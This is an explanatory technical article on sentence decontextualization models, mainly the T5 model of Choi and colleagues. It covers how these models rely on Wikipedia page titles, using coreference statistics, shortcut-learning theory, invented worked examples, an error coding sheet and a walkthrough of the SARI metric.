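# Reliance on page titles in models that rewrite sentences to stand alone

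## The rewriting task and what was reported about page titles

Decontextualization means rewriting a sentence from a document so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. For example, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" is clear on a Wikipedia page about Croatia's national football team, but a reader who sees only that sentence cannot tell which team or competition it refers to. Programs for question answering, summarization, fact-checking and search often extract single sentences from longer texts, and decontextualization is a way to restore the missing context.

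Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, defined the task, had annotators rewrite thousands of Wikipedia sentences, and trained models on the results. The models receive the title of the Wikipedia page and the text around the sentence. Reading their best model's output, the researchers noticed that it relied heavily on the title and sometimes left references to other people and things on the page unclear. The paper reports this in a single sentence. It matters because readers of a rewritten sentence usually don't have the page, so they can't check a name against it.

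### What counts as a valid rewrite

Choi and colleagues start from a sentence s and its context c, which is the sequence of sentences before it. A new sentence s′ is a valid decontextualization of s when it meets two conditions:

1. s′ is interpretable in the empty context, that is, with no sentences before it.
2. Read in that empty context, s′ has the same truth-conditional meaning that s has when it follows c.

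Truth-conditional meaning is the part of meaning that decides whether a sentence is true or false. It includes what each pronoun, partial name and description refers to, but not what a speaker only implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and is told that its best result was reaching the 2018 final, the answer implies no, but a valid rewrite need not preserve that implication. The rewrite also need not specify the time or place of writing, so "thus far" can remain, since its meaning depends on when the sentence was written.

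A rewrite that keeps an unexplained "she" breaks the first condition. A rewrite that replaces "she" with the wrong woman's name reads well alone, so it meets the first condition but breaks the second. Wrong names are much harder to catch than unexplained pronouns because the sentence looks complete.

Annotators made six types of edit to turn s into s′. Choi and colleagues counted them by hand in 200 examples. The shares below are of all 200, including sentences that needed no edit and those the annotators could not rewrite.

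| Edit type | Example | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun or noun phrase swap | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" | 40.5% |
| Name completion | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" | 11.5% |
| Removal of a discourse marker | "For instance," disappears from the start of the sentence | 3.5% |
| Bridging (a modifier for one noun phrase) | "all fights" becomes "all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" | 13% |
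| Global scoping (a modifier for the whole sentence) | "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" goes on the end of a sentence about a prize | 7% |
| Addition of helpful background | "Charles Darwin" becomes "Charles Darwin, an English naturalist and biologist" | 10% |

Swaps and name completions depend most directly on choosing a referent, because the editor has to decide which person or thing the original words refer to before typing a name. For bridging and global scoping, the editor instead has to supply a setting, such as a competition or a festival. Background additions are optional, and annotators used their own judgement about what a reader would know.

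Some sentences can't be made to stand alone with small edits. On a page about thermodynamic temperature, for example, a sentence that begins "The metals' ratios are even greater" makes sense only after a long comparison involving ice and water, so an editor would have to copy in most of the sentence before it. The instructions allowed only minor changes, mainly deleting phrases and copying a few from elsewhere in the document, so annotators marked such sentences, roughly one in ten, as infeasible.

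### The dataset

The sentences come from English Wikipedia pages in Natural Questions, a dataset that links questions to Wikipedia pages and, for many questions, to a short answer on the page. Choi and colleagues randomly picked questions with short answers. For each question, they took the sentence containing the answer and a second, random sentence from the same page. They report leaving out plot summaries, the first sentence of every page, and one-sentence paragraphs.

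The researchers used only encyclopedic text because they had found in a pilot study that sentences from news and literature depended on their surroundings in more complicated ways. Within Wikipedia, crowdworkers found popular historical and cultural subjects easier than medical or mathematical ones. The researchers sampled examples so that simple edits would be enough for about 90% of them. Results on this dataset therefore describe a fairly easy version of the problem.

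Twenty-eight annotators, all native English speakers in the United States, rewrote the sentences. They saw each target sentence (the sentence to be rewritten) inside its whole Wikipedia page and spent an average of four minutes on it. The training set has 11,290 examples with one human rewrite each. The development and test sets have 1,945 examples each, with responses from five annotators.

Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on feasibility in 85% of cases, but agreement corrected for chance was modest (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30, against 0.51 among the authors' own expert annotators). Only about a third of individual edits matched an edit by another annotator. Much of this disagreement is harmless. For a sentence about where "the competition" took place, one annotator wrote "American Baking Competition" and another added that it was a reality television series, and both rewrites are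 valid.

Four of the authors checked 100 crowdsourced rewrites from the evaluation data and judged 89% of them sufficiently and correctly decontextualized. If the training data are of similar quality, about one training rewrite in nine leaves a reference unclear or gets something wrong. Each training example has only one rewrite, so there is no second one to correct these mistakes.

### The model and its input

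A sequence-to-sequence model reads one string of text and writes another. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes its output one token at a time. Each new token depends on the whole input and on the tokens already written. For an input x and an output y of m tokens, the model computes

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x).

Choi and colleagues used T5, a model already trained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned it by continuing its training on their own examples, adjusting its weights to make the human rewrite a more probable output for each input. They fine-tuned two versions, T5-Base and the larger T5-11B, which has about 11 billion weights. They trained each in batches of 100 examples until the error on held-out data stopped falling, which took about 32,000 steps for T5-11B and 500,000 for T5-Base.

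The procedure gives credit based only on the words of the rewrite. If a name appears in both the page title and the paragraph, a model that takes it from the title gets the same credit as one that works it out from the paragraph.

The input is a single string with separator marks between its parts. The parts are, in order, the page title, the section titles, the part of the paragraph that precedes the target sentence, the target sentence, and the rest of the paragraph. "Paragraph" here does not include any titles.

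An invented Wikipedia page titled "Elena Marsh" contains this paragraph: "Marsh joined Ruth Adler's laboratory in Vienna in 1929. Adler had founded it in 1921 and died there in 1934. She was buried in Graz." The last sentence is the target. The model receives the page title first, then the two earlier sentences, then the target.

The model first writes a feasibility label indicating whether the sentence can be rewritten, needs no rewriting, or cannot be made to stand alone. It then writes a sentence, which should repeat the original if the label is either of the last two. For the invented page, the correct output is the label "feasible" followed by "Ruth Adler was buried in Graz."

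The paragraph makes clear who the target sentence refers to. The sentence before it is about Adler and ends with her death, so the burial is hers. The title points to Marsh, the page's main entity (the person, thing or event that the page is about). But if the target were the first sentence of the paragraph, a model would need the title to expand "Marsh" to "Elena Marsh", because her first name appears nowhere else in the input. A good model has to use the title for that first sentence but not for the one about the burial.

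For comparison, Choi and colleagues also built a simpler system from an existing coreference resolution program, which groups expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. The system replaced an expression with the earliest longer expression from the same group that came before it in the input. Since the title comes first in the input, the system would choose it whenever the program had grouped it with the pronoun. An engineer can inspect the grouping to see why this system inserted a name, whereas T5 produces no such intermediate record.

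### Why the title is in the input

Annotators could scroll through the whole page, but the model's input was limited to 512 tokens, too few for most full articles. Choi and colleagues describe the titles as an approximation to the missing page, chosen because they often contain important context. In their annotation pilots, they had found the page title "crucial for decontextualization" and section headings frequently necessary. Annotators in the first pilot marked 10–20% of examples as needing access to the full document. The researchers also tried adding the article's first paragraph to the input but saw no improvement.

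In one of their examples, from the page "We Don't Talk Anymore (Charlie Puth song)", a paragraph under the heading "Music video" describes a video's premiere and director and continues: "It shows Puth and Mirella Cardoso as his love interest." The preceding sentences don't give the song's name or Puth's first name. The page title gives both, and the two annotators whose rewrites appear in the paper added the song's name to the sentence. A model without the title would have had little chance of doing the same.

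In practice the task has always included the page title, and for good reason. This differs slightly from the formal definition, which limits the context to preceding sentences. But a title only supplies a name and doesn't show which sentences the name belongs in.

Later descriptions of the task mention the title less. In *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025) call the dataset a widely used benchmark and describe each example as a sentence, its context (the paragraph) and a rewritten sentence. In their tests, the fine-tuned T5-11B got higher automatic scores than GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, though those three models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better.

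*Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) describes a system that uses the earlier model outside Wikipedia, to rewrite claims for fact-checkers. The model's input there is context sentences generated in an earlier step, followed by the claim, with no slot for a title. An ordinary sentence therefore appears where the page title appeared in training. How a model that depends on titles behaves with such input is an open question, and it matters in practice to anyone who reuses the model.

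### The human evaluation and the remark about titles

Two of the authors compared rewrites by T5-11B with human rewrites on 100 examples from the evaluation set. For each example, they saw the model's rewrite and one randomly chosen human rewrite, in random order. They judged whether each was fluent and whether it was sufficiently and correctly decontextualized, which required resolving every possible ambiguity of reference. Then they said which they preferred, if either.

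Choi and colleagues report averages over the two judges. The model correctly decontextualized 67.5% of its rewrites, compared with 78.5% for the human ones. The model scored slightly higher on fluency, at 88.0% against 84.5%. One judge preferred the human rewrite 40 times and the model's 27 times, while the other preferred the human rewrite 30 times and the model's 21 times. When both judges had a preference, they agreed on 37 of 40 examples.

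With 100 examples, the 11-point gap in correctness has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points if the two sets of rewrites are treated as independent samples. The true margin may be narrower because both sets start from the same sentences. The preferences also favor the human rewrites, so it is reasonable to believe that people did better, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The sample also includes only sentences that both the model and at least two annotators edited. It therefore excludes sentences that the model wrongly left unchanged, and T5-11B edited fewer sentences than people did (61% against 77% on the test set). The 67.5% measures only the rewrites that the model attempted, so the model's success rate over all sentences that needed rewriting is probably lower.

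The remark about titles directly follows these results, in a short description of common errors. Most of the errors appear in both human and model rewrites, which sometimes fail to replace a generic phrase with a specific name or to add a needed modifier or date. The paper then adds, about T5 alone, that it "heavily relies on the title cues" and sometimes fails to clarify ambiguous entities other than the main entity of the page. It also reports that T5 made up false content in very few cases.

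The observation deserves some weight because the authors designed the task, annotated examples themselves and read the model's rewrites alongside human ones. They specifically report seeing title reliance in the model but not in people. However, they don't report how many outputs were affected or any experiment in which they removed or changed the title.

Without a count, the existing figures set only a loose upper limit. The authors do not say whether the remark is based on the same 100 outputs. If it is, unclarified entities can explain at most the 32.5% of rewrites that the judges found insufficient or incorrect. Missing modifiers and dates must explain some of those too.

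The claim about reliance is harder to assess because it concerns the cause of an output. Title reliance here means how much the title changes a rewrite when the paragraph already makes the referent clear. Readers cannot see this directly from the outputs. In the football example, the correct rewrite adds "in the FIFA World Cup", and "FIFA World Cup" appears in both the page title and the first sentence of the paragraph. The model could have taken the phrase from either, and the rewrite would look the same.

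On the invented page, the two sources give different names. A model could correctly write "Ruth Adler was buried in Graz". It could leave "She was buried in Graz" unchanged, which is the failure the authors describe, where an entity other than the main one stays unclear. Or it could write "Elena Marsh was buried in Graz" if it had learned to replace any pronoun with the name in the title. That would be a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on most training examples but fails when the cue and the correct answer differ. The authors do not mention wrong names of this kind. They may have counted some among their few cases of false content, or they may have seen none. The remark makes it plausible that a title-reliant model would produce such names, but this is still only an inference.

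## Why the title is so often the right answer in Wikipedia data

A Wikipedia page is mostly about the thing in its title, so guessing that an unclear pronoun or partial name refers to that thing will often be right. Researchers can measure how often before training any model, either by counting references in ordinary Wikipedia text or by scoring a simple rule that uses the title without reading the paragraph.

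### How often a page refers to its main entity

Ghaddar and Langlais (2016), in *Coreference in Wikipedia*, tried to find every expression in an article that refers to the article's main entity. They used WikiCoref, 30 English Wikipedia articles in which annotators had grouped the expressions that refer to the same thing. The articles contain roughly 7,000 such expressions in 1,469 groups. About 1,800 of the expressions, or 25%, refer to the main entities. On average, an article refers to its main entity about 60 times and to each of the other annotated things three or four times.

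Pronouns are more lopsided still. Of 1,334 pronouns, 627 (47%) refer to the main entity. Ghaddar and Langlais scored a baseline that assumes every pronoun does. Its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, is 46.7%, and its recall, the share of true cases that it finds, is 100%. The usual combined score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 63.7%.

The rule's F1 is higher than its accuracy because always predicting that a pronoun refers to the title gives perfect recall. The prediction is right slightly less than half the time, but no other single guess is likely to be right nearly as often, because the remaining pronouns refer to many different things.

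Ghaddar and Langlais then trained a classifier for pronouns, adding information in stages. With only the pronoun and its frequency in the article, F1 was 74.1. Adding the main entity's type, gender and number raised it to 81.4. Adding the pronoun's position raised it to 84.6, because pronouns at the start of a section or paragraph often refer to the main entity. Parts of speech around the pronoun raised it to 85.9. Only the last stage, which reached 89.0, added information about other entities in the sentence that the pronoun might fit. A program can therefore do quite well on these articles without that information. Most of the classifier's remaining pronoun errors came from too little information about the surrounding noun phrases. For example, the Johnston Atoll page describes how Congress cut the funds for a mission, "bringing it to an end", and the classifier linked "it" to the atoll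 instead of the mission.

Names and descriptions show a similar pattern. When the researchers let a basic classifier compare each expression with the page title, its F1 rose from 61.6 to 75.8, mostly because precision rose from 60.9% to 85.6%.

These figures cover all pronouns, including those an editor could leave alone because their referent appears earlier in the same sentence. The main entity's share could be higher or lower than 47% among the pronouns an editor has to replace.

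Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) used harder cases in *Mind the GAP*. Their dataset, GAP, has 4,454 Wikipedia passages, each with a gendered pronoun and two names it might refer to. Because pronouns often refer to the subject of the page, they balanced passages that mention the subject against passages that don't, reaching a ratio of 1.3 to 1.

The researchers tried several simple rules on these passages. One chooses the nearest name with the same grammatical role as the pronoun, such as a subject for a subject pronoun. It scored an F1 of 66.9 on the test set. When they changed the rule to prefer names that share a word with the page title, the score rose to 70.6. (The paper's text puts the gain at 2%, but its tables show almost four points on both the development and test sets.) Webster and colleagues took the small gain as a sign that their balancing had worked. The gain also means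 that the title was still informative in passages chosen to defeat easy rules. Choosing the name that occurs most often in the passage did much less well, scoring 47.7 on the development set against 41.5 for a random choice.

### What happens in rewriting datasets

Annotation rules can strengthen the link between the title and the right answer. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset with over 120,000 training examples in which a model receives a Wikipedia table with some cells highlighted and writes a sentence about them. Annotators produced the target sentences by taking real Wikipedia sentences, deleting whatever the table didn't support, and making the rest stand alone.

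For that last step, the annotators identified the sentence's main topic. If it was a pronoun or another ambiguous phrase, they replaced it with a name from the table or its metadata, which included the page and section titles. They could make at most one replacement, because Parikh and colleagues had found that making several led to excessive clarification. In a check of 100 examples, one replacement was always enough. For a table from the page "Gabriele Becker", for instance, an annotator changed "she" to "Gabriele Becker".

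A rule like this directs the annotator to the topic of the sentence, which is often also the topic of the page, and leaves other unclear references alone. In a random sample of 100 sentences, 82% required the page title and 19% the section title. The researchers also trained a model on the highlighted cells with and without the two titles. It scored 43.9 with the titles and 36.9 without them on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a text shares with human versions. These results show how much a Wikipedia rewriting task can depend on the title, but the model comparison doesn't separate the page title from the section title. The 82% also can't be applied to Choi and colleagues' data, because their annotators could make several edits per sentence.

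A closer parallel is CANARD, a dataset of 40,527 questions from conversations about Wikipedia sections. In *Can You Unpack That?*, Elgohary, Peskov and Boyd-Graber had people rewrite each question to make sense without the conversation. They then compared a trained sequence-to-sequence model with a rule that replaces the first pronoun in the question with the Wikipedia article's title. On the test set, copying the question unchanged scored 36.3 BLEU, the rule scored 47.4, and the trained model scored 49.7. Without any training, the rule achieved 11 of the 13 points that the model gained over copying.

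Later models improved on the title rule only gradually. *Hierarchical Context Tagging for Utterance Rewriting* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2022) lists five trained systems with scores from 38.1 to 52.1, so at least one did worse than the rule.

BLEU makes the rule look better than it is, though. Elgohary and colleagues found that only about a third of the rule's outputs were close to the human rewrite, and concluded that replacing pronouns alone could not fix the rest. Many questions needed more than one addition, or a detail from an earlier answer. A researcher who saw only the BLEU scores might think a model had learned to follow a conversation when it had mostly learned to insert the title.

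### Counting title words in human rewrites

Choi and colleagues report how often each type of edit occurs in their data, but not how many of the inserted words come from the title. Anyone with the dataset can count them. The table below counts them in four human rewrites from their paper. It includes only words that don't appear in the original sentence, leaves out articles and prepositions, and treats "team's" as "team".

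| Page title | Words added | Found in the page title | Found in the preceding sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia at the FIFA World Cup | Croatia, national, football, team, FIFA, World, Cup | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| We Don't Talk Anymore (Charlie Puth song), one annotator | We, Don't, Talk, Anymore, music, video, Charlie | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| We Don't Talk Anymore (Charlie Puth song), another annotator | We, Don't, Talk, Anymore, Charlie, song, music, video | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
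| Gemini (Constellation) | Greek, mythology | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The examples differ in what they could teach a model. For the song, most of the added words appear only in the title. For Gemini, the title doesn't help, and a model has to find "Greek mythology" in the paragraph. In the football example, "Croatia" and "FIFA World Cup" appear in both the title and the paragraph, but "national football team" appears only in the paragraph, so copying the title would not produce the whole phrase.

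Four examples say nothing about the dataset as a whole. To do the same count over the training set:

1. Keep the examples that annotators marked as feasible and actually edited. These are about 60% of the 11,290 training examples, or roughly 6,800.
2. Put the original, the rewrite, the titles and the paragraph in lower case, and remove punctuation and possessive endings.
3. List the words in each rewrite that don't occur in the original sentence, and drop articles and prepositions.
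4. Sort each added word into one of four groups: in the page title only, in the paragraph or section titles only, in both, or in neither.
5. Repeat the count with the title of a randomly chosen other page, to see how much overlap arises by chance.

Words that appear in both the page title and the paragraph or section titles matter most here, because training rewards a model equally for taking them from either source. A rule of always using the page title fails on words found only in the paragraph or section titles. If those words are rare, training on this data does little to teach a model to use anything besides the page title.

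Whether a rewrite shares words with the title is only a rough guide to whether it refers to the page's main entity. On the invented page about Elena Marsh, a rewrite that names her father, "John Marsh", would share a word with the title but refer to someone else. A rewrite might also refer to her by a nickname that isn't in the title. Checking a random sample of pronoun swaps and name completions by hand would give a better estimate of how often they refer to the main entity. With a sample of 200 and a true share near 80%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 6 points.

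Choi and colleagues did not test a title rule like CANARD's, which would be a useful addition. They scored their models with SARI, which compares the words a system added and deleted with those that human editors added and deleted. On added words in the test set, T5-11B scored 43 and the untrained coreference system scored 23. If a program that only replaced the first pronoun with the page title scored close to 43, then a system could get most of what SARI rewards in this dataset without using the paragraph.

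### How training rewards the title

Training lowers a model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct output, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows quickly as the probability falls. When a rewrite replaces a pronoun with a name, most of the loss comes from the first token of the name, because the rest is easy to predict, as "Adler" is after "Ruth". Each replacement is therefore roughly one choice among the candidate referents.

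Suppose that a typical replacement has five candidates. A model that knows nothing about them gives each a probability of 0.2, and its average loss is

−ln(0.2) = 1.61 nats.

Now suppose that the main entity is correct 80% of the time. A model that has learned only this fact gives the main entity a probability of 0.8 and each of the four others 0.05. Its average loss is

−0.8 × ln(0.8) − 0.2 × ln(0.05) = 0.18 + 0.60 = 0.78 nats.

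About half the loss has gone, and the model hasn't used the paragraph. The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often the main entity is right. The same calculation for other rates, still with five candidates, gives:

| Main entity correct | Average loss (nats) | Reduction from uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 1.43 | 11% |
| 60% | 1.23 | 24% |
| 80% | 0.78 | 52% |
| 90% | 0.46 | 71% |

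The 47% in the top row is the rate for all pronouns in WikiCoref. If the rate among replacements in the decontextualization data were that low, the title alone would help a model little. This is the main reason to do the count before assuming the title explains most of the data.

Even when the main entity is the correct referent 80% of the time, training still pushes the model to read the paragraph. Of the remaining loss of 0.78 nats, 0.60 come from the 20% of cases in which the main entity is wrong. A model that always gave the correct referent a probability of 0.95 would have a loss of 0.05 nats. So a high rate explains why a model would learn to use the title, but not why it would fail to learn to use the paragraph as well.

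Models may rely on the title partly because the exceptions are few and varied. Pronoun and noun phrase swaps occur in about 40% of examples, which would be some 4,600 in the training set. If the main entity were correct in 80% of them, it would be wrong in about 900, and some of those would contain annotators' mistakes. The clue to the right answer might also be different in each, such as a death in the previous sentence, a change of subject, or a job that only one of the candidates held, while the title is always at the start of the input.

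### Shortcuts and easy cues

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe the general problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). In their account, a shortcut works well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data, and only systematically different data expose it. They trained a small neural network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network correctly classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing because it had learned location instead of shape.

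A model could have classified the original pictures by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on pictures with the same arrangement wouldn't show which rule it used. The decontextualization data have the same limitation. Choi and colleagues took their training and test sentences from Wikipedia in the same way, so if the title is usually the right answer in the training set, it is usually right in the test set too.

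Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to both the data, which must contain one, and the learning method, which must be able to use any cue that separates right from wrong answers. Many shortcuts come from real regularities. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to recognize cows by the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. More photographs won't necessarily help if the cows in them also stand on grass. Similarly, adding more Wikipedia sentences to a rewriting dataset would not weaken the link between pages and their titles.

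This does not explain why a network would prefer an easy cue to a more accurate one. A common answer is that neural networks have a simplicity bias, so they tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) made the question more precise by distinguishing a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the correct answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

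The researchers built artificial datasets with two cues, one of which was right 90% of the time. They made the other less predictive but more available, for instance by making its signal larger. When the difference in availability was large enough, networks relied more on the less predictive cue. This preference grew with the number of layers and was stronger in networks with nonlinear units, which practical systems use, than in linear ones. The result also held for images in which the colors of a circle and a square served as the cues. A standard image network relied more on the circle's color when the circle was larger, even though the square's color was more predictive. The researchers also derived the effect mathematically for two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions.

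The page title looks like a highly available cue because it is short, it comes first, and a separator marks where it ends. To work out from the paragraph that "she" means Ruth Adler, a model has to connect several sentences. Applying the theory to this case is an inference, because Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers on artificial data and images and did not test text generation.

T5 also differs from their networks because its earlier training on text may have given it some ability to resolve pronouns. Webster and colleagues found a hint of this in a Transformer, the type of network T5 uses, which they had trained only to translate English into German. A Transformer has components called attention heads, which determine how strongly each word influences the processing of others. Choosing the name that one of these heads connected most strongly to the pronoun gave an F1 of 55.0 on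 the GAP development set, against 41.5 for random choice. A pretrained model may therefore be better able to use the evidence in the paragraph than a network trained from scratch, though 55.0 was still well below the score of the grammatical-role rule.

Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024) provide some related evidence in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, which examines errors by two T5 models they fine-tuned on ToTTo. In political tables with several leaders, the models tended to favor the one named first, for example in the table's title, even when that person had lost the election. The cause could be the title or just the early position, and many of the tables had other defects. But one would expect this kind of error if the models gave too much weight to an early, prominent name.

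### When using the title becomes a shortcut

The title is real evidence and often the only place in the input that names the referent, so a high rate of title use is not in itself a fault. In one ToTTo example, a model given the highlighted cells and the titles correctly wrote that Pillarella played Tommy in the film *Pizza Bagel*. Given only the cells, it wrote that someone called Harris played the part.

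Hermann and colleagues' definition of bias allows for this. They compare a trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data:

bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the best classifier.

If two cues are correlated, even the best classifier may rely partly on the weaker one, and only reliance beyond that level counts as bias. For decontextualization, the baseline would be an ideal reader who has both the title and the paragraph and weighs them correctly.

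The sentence "She was buried in Graz" from the invented page shows the difference. Suppose that before reading the paragraph, an ideal reader gives Elena Marsh a probability of 0.8 and Ruth Adler 0.05, as in the calculation above, so the odds are 16 to 1 for Marsh. If the mention of Adler's death in the previous sentence favors Adler by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are 1,000/16, or about 62 to 1 for Adler. The reader has used the title, but the evidence in the paragraph outweighs it, and between the two women Adler has a probability of 98%.

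Suppose a model gives the same evidence a weight of only 10 to 1. The combined odds are then 16 to 10 in favor of Marsh, a probability of 62%, so the model names the wrong woman. It used the same reasonable starting odds for Wikipedia pages but gave the paragraph too little weight.

Using the title is therefore a shortcut when the paragraph already identifies the referent but the title still affects the model's choice. Using it to expand "Marsh" to "Elena Marsh" is not a shortcut, because the person stays the same. Choosing the main entity when the paragraph leaves two candidates open is not a shortcut either, because the main entity is the better guess, although a reader of the rewrite can't tell that the model guessed.

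## The errors to look for in rewritten sentences

A model that gives the title too much weight should make recognizable errors in its rewrites. The coding sheet below lists five. Choi and colleagues noticed one of them in T5-11B's output, and the other four are inferences about what such a model would do. Here, a "secondary entity" is any person or thing in the sentence other than the page's main entity.

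Three of the examples come from the invented page about Elena Marsh, with the sentence "Marsh edited Adler's papers" added to its paragraph. The false scope example comes from an invented page titled "1998 Harbour Film Festival", with this paragraph: "The main prize went to *Salt*. The film had opened in Oslo that spring. It won the critics' prize there." The last example pairs a real sentence from the Charlie Puth page with an invented rewrite.

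| Error | Example | Record it when | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear secondary entity | "Marsh edited Adler's papers" becomes "Elena Marsh edited Adler's papers" | The rewrite makes the main entity clear but not a secondary one that the paragraph identifies | Choi and colleagues noticed it |
| Wrong main entity | "She was buried in Graz" becomes "Elena Marsh was buried in Graz" | The rewrite names the main entity where the paragraph shows that the sentence is about something else | Inferred |
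| False scope | "It won the critics' prize there" becomes "*Salt* won the critics' prize at the 1998 Harbour Film Festival" | The rewrite adds a place, event or period from the title, and the page doesn't support the result | Inferred |
| Missed gap | The original is "Elena Marsh edited Adler's papers", and the model labels it as needing no rewriting | The model leaves the sentence unchanged, and only a secondary entity is unclear | Inferred |
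| Ambiguous title name | "The music video premiered on August 2, 2016" becomes "The 'We Don't Talk Anymore' music video premiered on August 2, 2016" | The rewrite takes the right name from the title, but the name fits other things too and the sentence doesn't show which one it means | Inferred |

### Using the coding sheet

A coder who sees the model's rewrite first may accept a plausible name without checking it, so it is better to begin with the original sentence:

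1. Read the target sentence in its paragraph. List every expression that a reader would not understand without the page, and write down what each refers to.
2. For each one, note whether the full name appears in the page title, the section titles, the paragraph, or none of them.
3. Read the model's label and rewrite. Mark each listed expression as clear and correct, clear but wrong, or still unclear.
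4. Check whether each phrase the model added is true of this sentence, even if it is true of the page in general.

The released data contain most of what a coder needs. nfliu's *Dataset Card for "decontextualization"*, which describes a copy of the data on the website Hugging Face, lists each example's page title, section titles, paragraph and article address, along with each annotator's ID number, verdict and rewrite.

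People can judge finished rewrites fairly consistently. In *Get the Gist?*, Kane and Schubert (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite sentences from the same dataset, giving it 20 examples for each kind of edit instead of fine-tuning it. The two authors independently judged 100 of its rewrites and 100 human ones. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.76 for one set and 0.68 for the other.

An unclear secondary entity is often only a partial name. On a poster about their work, Choi and colleagues show a rewrite of "It stars professional dancer Lauren Taft alongside Petricca" in which "It" becomes the music video for "Shut Up and Dance" and "Petricca" becomes "Nicholas Petricca". A rewrite that named the song but left "Petricca" unchanged would match the pattern they describe. A coder should record it as this error only if "Nicholas" appears in the paragraph. If his first name appears only elsewhere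 on the page, the model never received it.

False scope is easy to miss because the added phrase is usually about the right subject. The same poster has a rewrite about the most viewed music video "on Youtube" within 24 hours of its release. The paragraph printed in the paper mentions only online videos, so adding "on Youtube" makes the claim narrower than the original sentence. The paper's version of the rewrite doesn't include the phrase.

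A name taken from a page title can be ambiguous even when a person inserts it. Wikipedia calls the page "We Don't Talk Anymore (Charlie Puth song)" because other songs have the same name, including one by Cliff Richard. One human rewrite of the sentence about the video's cast leaves out the words in brackets, but it is still clear because Charlie Puth's full name appears later in the sentence. In the premiere example, a reader has only a date to identify the song. Ambiguous names are also a problem in fact-checking, where a claim about the wrong person can look false.

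### How common wrong names could have been

When a model replaces a reference to someone else with the main entity's name, the rewrite is usually false. Choi and colleagues noticed little false content in the outputs they read, so such substitutions can't have been common there if they counted a wrong name as made-up content. They might not have, since a name copied from the title is in the input.

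If a coder finds no wrong names in 100 outputs, the true rate could still be up to about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. In many of those outputs, the model could not have made the mistake, because the unclear expression referred to the main entity. If only 20 of the 100 sentences had a pronoun or partial name for someone else, the error rate in such sentences could be up to 14%, even with no errors found. A coder should therefore report wrong names as a share of the sentences in which they could have occurred, as well as a share of all rewrites.

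### Errors with other causes

Many faulty rewrites probably have little to do with the title, including those that lack a needed modifier or date. Kane and Schubert give an example that lacks both. The original paragraph describes the first North American cat show, held in New York in May 1895, and the sentence to be rewritten says that a cat called Cosey was named Best in Show. GPT-3.5 added that Cosey was a female Maine Coon brown tabby but didn't identify the show. The human rewrite added "in the first North American cat show in May 1895."

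Kane and Schubert also counted the errors in the rewrites they both judged invalid. Fifteen had an unclear pronoun or noun phrase, four lacked a modifier and two kept a discourse marker that made no sense alone. Unclear references were common even though the system apparently had no page titles to rely on, since the contexts in the printed examples contain none.

One of those examples reverses the pattern seen in T5. The context introduces "Ms. Jackson" as a song by OutKast, and the next sentence begins "It was released on October 3, 2000". GPT-3.5 replaced "their" in "their fourth album" with OutKast's name but left "It" unchanged. The context looks like the opening of the song's page, so the model clarified the secondary entity, the band, but not the main one, the song.

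Rewrites can also misplace phrases when the title isn't the cause. Deng and colleagues present as a success a rewrite about the soap opera character Ashley Abbott, which says that Eileen Davidson originated the role in 1982 "before departing in 1988, until Davidson's return in 1999". The last phrase comes from the paragraph, but there it gives the end of another actress's time in the role. The rewrite makes a scope error by attaching it to Davidson's departure.

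To help separate these cases, a coder can take the expressions that needed clarifying and referred to entities named in the paragraph, then count how often the model clarified main entities and how often it clarified secondary ones. If it succeeded for 90 of 100 main entities but 30 of 50 secondary ones, that would confirm the pattern Choi and colleagues noticed. It would not establish the cause, since secondary entities may be harder to identify.

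### How SARI is calculated

Choi and colleagues chose SARI as their main automatic measure. It compares three versions of a sentence: the original, the system's output and a human rewrite, called the reference. The added words are those in the output but not in the original. The score for them is

precision = added words also in the reference / all words the system added

recall = added words also in the reference / all words the reference added.

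F1 combines the two as before. The same calculation applies to deleted words, those in the original but not in the rewrite. Each test sentence has several references, so a word that appears in one of four references counts as a quarter. Choi and colleagues add up the counts for all sentences before calculating the scores.

Suppose the page about Elena Marsh also says: "Her father, John Marsh, ran a school in Leeds. He sold it in 1931." The target is the second sentence, and the only reference is "John Marsh sold the school in Leeds in 1931." The reference adds five words (John, Marsh, the, school, Leeds) and deletes two (he, it). The second "in" doesn't count as an addition because the original sentence already contains that word.

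| Output | Quality | Added words, F1 | Deleted words, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena Marsh sold the school in Leeds in 1931. | False | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| He sold the school in Leeds in 1931. | Unclear | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| John Marsh, the father of Elena Marsh, sold the school in Leeds in 1931. | Correct | 0.77 | 1.00 |

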